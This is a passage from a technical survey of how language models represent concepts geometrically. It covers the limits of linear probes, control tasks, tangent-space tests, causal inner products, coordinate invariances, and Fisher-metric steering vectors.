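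Extrinsic curvature causes problems for linear tools. A straight path leaves a bent wire, which has no intrinsic curvature, just as it leaves a globe. A globe does have intrinsic curvature, so no flat map of it is accurate. Yet three linear probes, one for each coordinate of the surrounding space, can recover a position on it exactly. Intrinsic curvature would therefore not refute the claim that a concept occupies a small linear subspace.

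### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A linear probe can read a concept perfectly even when the model represents it along a curve. Suppose a concept's values z are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a model represents each value as the point (z, 5z²) on a parabola. A linear probe makes no errors because the first coordinate is z itself, yet a linear function of z explains only 13% of the variance in the points.

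Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) that such cases are easy to produce, because a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. They passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then a small network. Even when the network was untrained, a linear probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly once there were about 100 features.

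To tell the cases apart, they reversed the prediction and measured how much of the variance in the features they could predict linearly from the two numbers. It was about 20% for a wide untrained network and 78% for trained networks of width 1,024, or 99% with a penalty on large weights, even though linear probes were perfect on both the untrained and trained networks.

They then turned to vision models. A linear probe on DINOv3 explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. In the other direction, the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the model's features, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. Part of what the probe found also depended on the drawing style. When the researchers trained probes on one style and tested them on another, the correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. (This experiment used averages over image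 patches.)

A low backward score doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis, because Kutluozen and colleagues test for something stricter. If a model had 1,000 independent linear features of equal variance, each would explain 0.1% of the total variance. A language model has to represent many concepts, so we should expect each to score low. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that curved concepts would score low too.

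The number of examples also matters. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Simon Kornblith and colleagues that when representations have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, an invertible linear map can generally turn one set of activations into any other. For example, with 4,096 coordinates and 4,000 texts, a language model's activations would be linearly equivalent to a table of random numbers.

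Testing the probe on new texts guards against this, but not against every kind of memorisation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same label wherever the word occurred. These labels contain no grammatical information, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the words. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, and measured accuracy on sentences not used in training.

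| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's advantage of 0.1 points isn't evidence that parts of speech lie on a curve, because the network was also much better at memorising. The linear probe got 71% on meaningless labels, so its accuracy on parts of speech may also partly reflect memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label.

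Control tasks can be designed to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC than the control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B.

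A linear probe can also fail when the model does represent the information linearly, because researchers may be probing for the wrong features. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers first tried linear probes for black and white pieces. Those probes were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while later probes for "my piece" and "your piece" were right 99% of the time.

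A direction that predicts a concept well may still have little effect when used for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to between 8 and 128 directions with large effects on later computation. Across 50 concepts, this made the probes much better steering vectors and largely preserved their ability to detect the concept. Ordinary probes had evidently relied on some directions that predict the concept but barely affect the output.

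### Looking for straight features in the tangent space

If an activation is a sum of straight features whose strengths can vary freely, increasing them all by the same small proportion moves it directly away from the origin. An activation on a circle around the origin can move only along the circle, at right angles to its own direction. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) built a test on this difference. The tangent space at an activation contains the directions in which nearby activations vary. The part of the activation inside this space should come mostly from straight features, and the part at right angles to the space, called the normal part, should come mostly from curved ones.

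Researchers estimated a tangent space by taking the main directions of variation among similar tokens at the model's input, then calculating how small changes along those directions would affect the activation at a later layer.

The first test of the method used a small network with 16 coordinates that performed two tasks: adding numbers modulo 53 (as on a clock with 53 hours) and reproducing a list of eight numbers. The network used two circles for the addition and straight features for the list. With only the tangent part of each activation, it still reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved the addition but ruined the network's ability to reproduce the list.

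The team then applied the method to Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B. They used the J-lens, which multiplies an activation by its average effect on the final layer and converts the result into token scores. They checked how highly the expected token ranked on six sets of test prompts.

In Qwen, the tangent part gave better rankings than the whole activation on five sets and equally good ones on poetry. In OLMo and Llama, it did better on the multilingual, typo and word-association prompts and matched the whole activation on poetry. But for intermediate results in sums, the normal part did better than the whole activation in OLMo, and in Llama each part alone did worse than the whole. Results on questions that needed several facts varied between models.

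This is consistent with most features being straight and some number features being curved, but three things could distort the result. The J-lens is itself a linear map, so it may favour linear features. Nearly constant norms could also make straight features look curved, because on an exact sphere no activation lies in its own tangent space, whether its features are straight or curved. Finally, a mean that all activations share doesn't vary, so it falls largely into the normal part. Keeping only the tangent part would then work much like centring, which could improve the rankings on its own.

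Mackey and colleagues measure from the origin because, they argue, RMSNorm and the additive residual stream give the zero vector a special role. They also did preliminary work on other centres and ways of measuring length, and they describe the method as a heuristic.

### When an angle depends on the coordinates

Researchers often call two concepts independent because their directions are at right angles. Park and colleagues show that training doesn't determine which directions are at right angles at the model's output. Each word's score is the dot product of the model's final vector with that word's unembedding vector. Suppose the final vector is (2, 1) and two word vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The scores are 2 and 3. If we change the final vector to (2, 3) and the word vectors to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are still 2 and 3, but the word vectors are now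 at right angles. Linear maps can make this change for every text and every word at once, so the two versions of the model always give the same predictions.

Park and colleagues therefore choose a way of measuring angles that puts freely varying concepts at right angles. For example, language and gender can vary freely because English and French each have a word for "king" and a word for "queen". Their causal inner product is

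⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula assumes that one such concept tells us almost nothing about the other in a randomly chosen word. Even then, it is one choice from a family, since the theory leaves as many numbers free as there are coordinates.

The same matrix connects the measurement and intervention versions. If g is the concept's direction among the word vectors, which works as a probe, then C⁻¹g is the matching steering vector. The team tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired words pointed in a common direction. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

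Most of the concepts were also nearly at right angles under the causal inner product, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Using the causal inner product is equivalent to transforming the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, then measuring ordinary angles. When vectors vary equally in thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. The criticism also applies to Park et al.'s follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the theory to more than 900 concepts, including ones without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal".

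The number of dimensions also limits how many concepts can be perpendicular to each other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so changing one must affect another. If a model has more concepts than coordinates, no choice of inner product removes this limit.

The probe weights and steering vector for the same feature can point in very different directions, which makes the term "concept direction" ambiguous. Suppose one feature adds (1, 0) to an activation and another adds (100, −1). The probe weights (1, 100) give 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so they measure the first feature perfectly, but they are 89 degrees from its steering vector, (1, 0). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that such near-perpendicular pairs are possible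 in general, but impossible if the probe and feature vectors all have lengths close to 1.

### Which transformations should leave a claim true?

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is incomplete without specifying the set of coordinate changes, called a group, that should leave it true. Fewer quantities keep their meaning under a larger group.

| Allowed changes of coordinates | What keeps its meaning |
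|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Distances, and angles between concept directions |
| The same, plus uniform rescaling | Ratios of distances, and angles between concept directions |
| Any invertible linear map, plus shifts | Whether points lie on a line or in a plane, and whether some linear probe with an offset separates them |

The claim that a concept is curved is more robust than the claim that activations lie on a sphere. An invertible linear map can turn a sphere into an ellipsoid, and then the norms are no longer constant. Such a map can also turn a circle into an ellipse, but never into a straight line. So if the weekdays lie on a circle in one set of coordinates, they still lie on a closed curve after any invertible linear change of coordinates.

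The architecture limits the choice of group. If we can change a model's weights in a way that alters an angle but not the outputs, that angle isn't a property of what the model computes. For example, in attention without rotary position encoding, we can apply any invertible linear map to the keys and compensate in the queries, because attention uses only their dot products. The cosine between two keys therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce. Yao and colleagues show that rotary encoding narrows the allowed changes but doesn't make the cosine invariant.

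Angles are better justified in the residual stream, because RMSNorm divides by the ordinary Euclidean length. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which rotations and reflections leave such a model's function unchanged. If the gains are separate parameters and no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, we can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. If we move the gains into the neighbouring weights, any rotation is allowed. For LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean, we can reorder coordinates but can only flip all their signs together.

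All of these changes preserve lengths and angles. We can also rescale the activations uniformly, because if we double the token embeddings and the output of every block, each normalisation layer cancels the doubling (apart from the tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The absolute norm of an activation is therefore arbitrary, but the norm's coefficient of variation and the cosines between activations are not. This makes the spherical picture well defined in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, though cosine may still be a poor measure of how similar two activations are in meaning.

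### Measuring distance by the effect on the output

We could instead call two activations close if they lead to similar predictions. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) defines such a distance for a small change δ to an activation:

change in the next-token probabilities ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. J describes how a small change to the activation alters the vector that the unembedding receives, and H describes how a change to that vector alters the probabilities. G is called the pullback Fisher metric because it uses a distance between outputs to define a distance at an earlier layer.

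*Prompt Geometry* (2026) cites a measurement on GPT-2 in which this distance differed from the Euclidean one by more than 97%, and only a few percent of the dimensions had much effect on the output.

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used G to choose steering vectors. Ordinary steering would add a multiple of q, the direction in which a concept's score rises fastest. Their method instead adds a multiple of G⁻¹q, with a small correction because G usually has no exact inverse. Suppose q is (1, 1), and a step along the first coordinate disturbs the output 100 times as much as an equal step along the second. By the formula above, raising the score by 1 disturbs the output by 12.6 if the step is along q, but by only 0.5 if the step is almost entirely along the second coordinate.

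They tested the method on three verb changes, such as "run" to "runs", and measured how much steering disturbed the probabilities of unrelated words. For the same change in the verb, a version with the Euclidean metric typically disturbed them 1.3 times as much on GPT-2 Small and, in early and middle layers, 1.8 times as much on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much on Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that Euclidean length is the wrong way to measure the size of a steering change, though verb endings are a much simpler target than honesty or refusal.

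Just before the final normalisation, lengthening an activation doesn't change the prediction, so the output-based metric G, like the spherical picture, puts all activations with the same direction at zero distance from one another. But G also gives almost no length to many movements across the sphere that the Euclidean metric would count in full. Because G depends on the current activation, two concept directions can be at right angles under it for one prompt and not for another.
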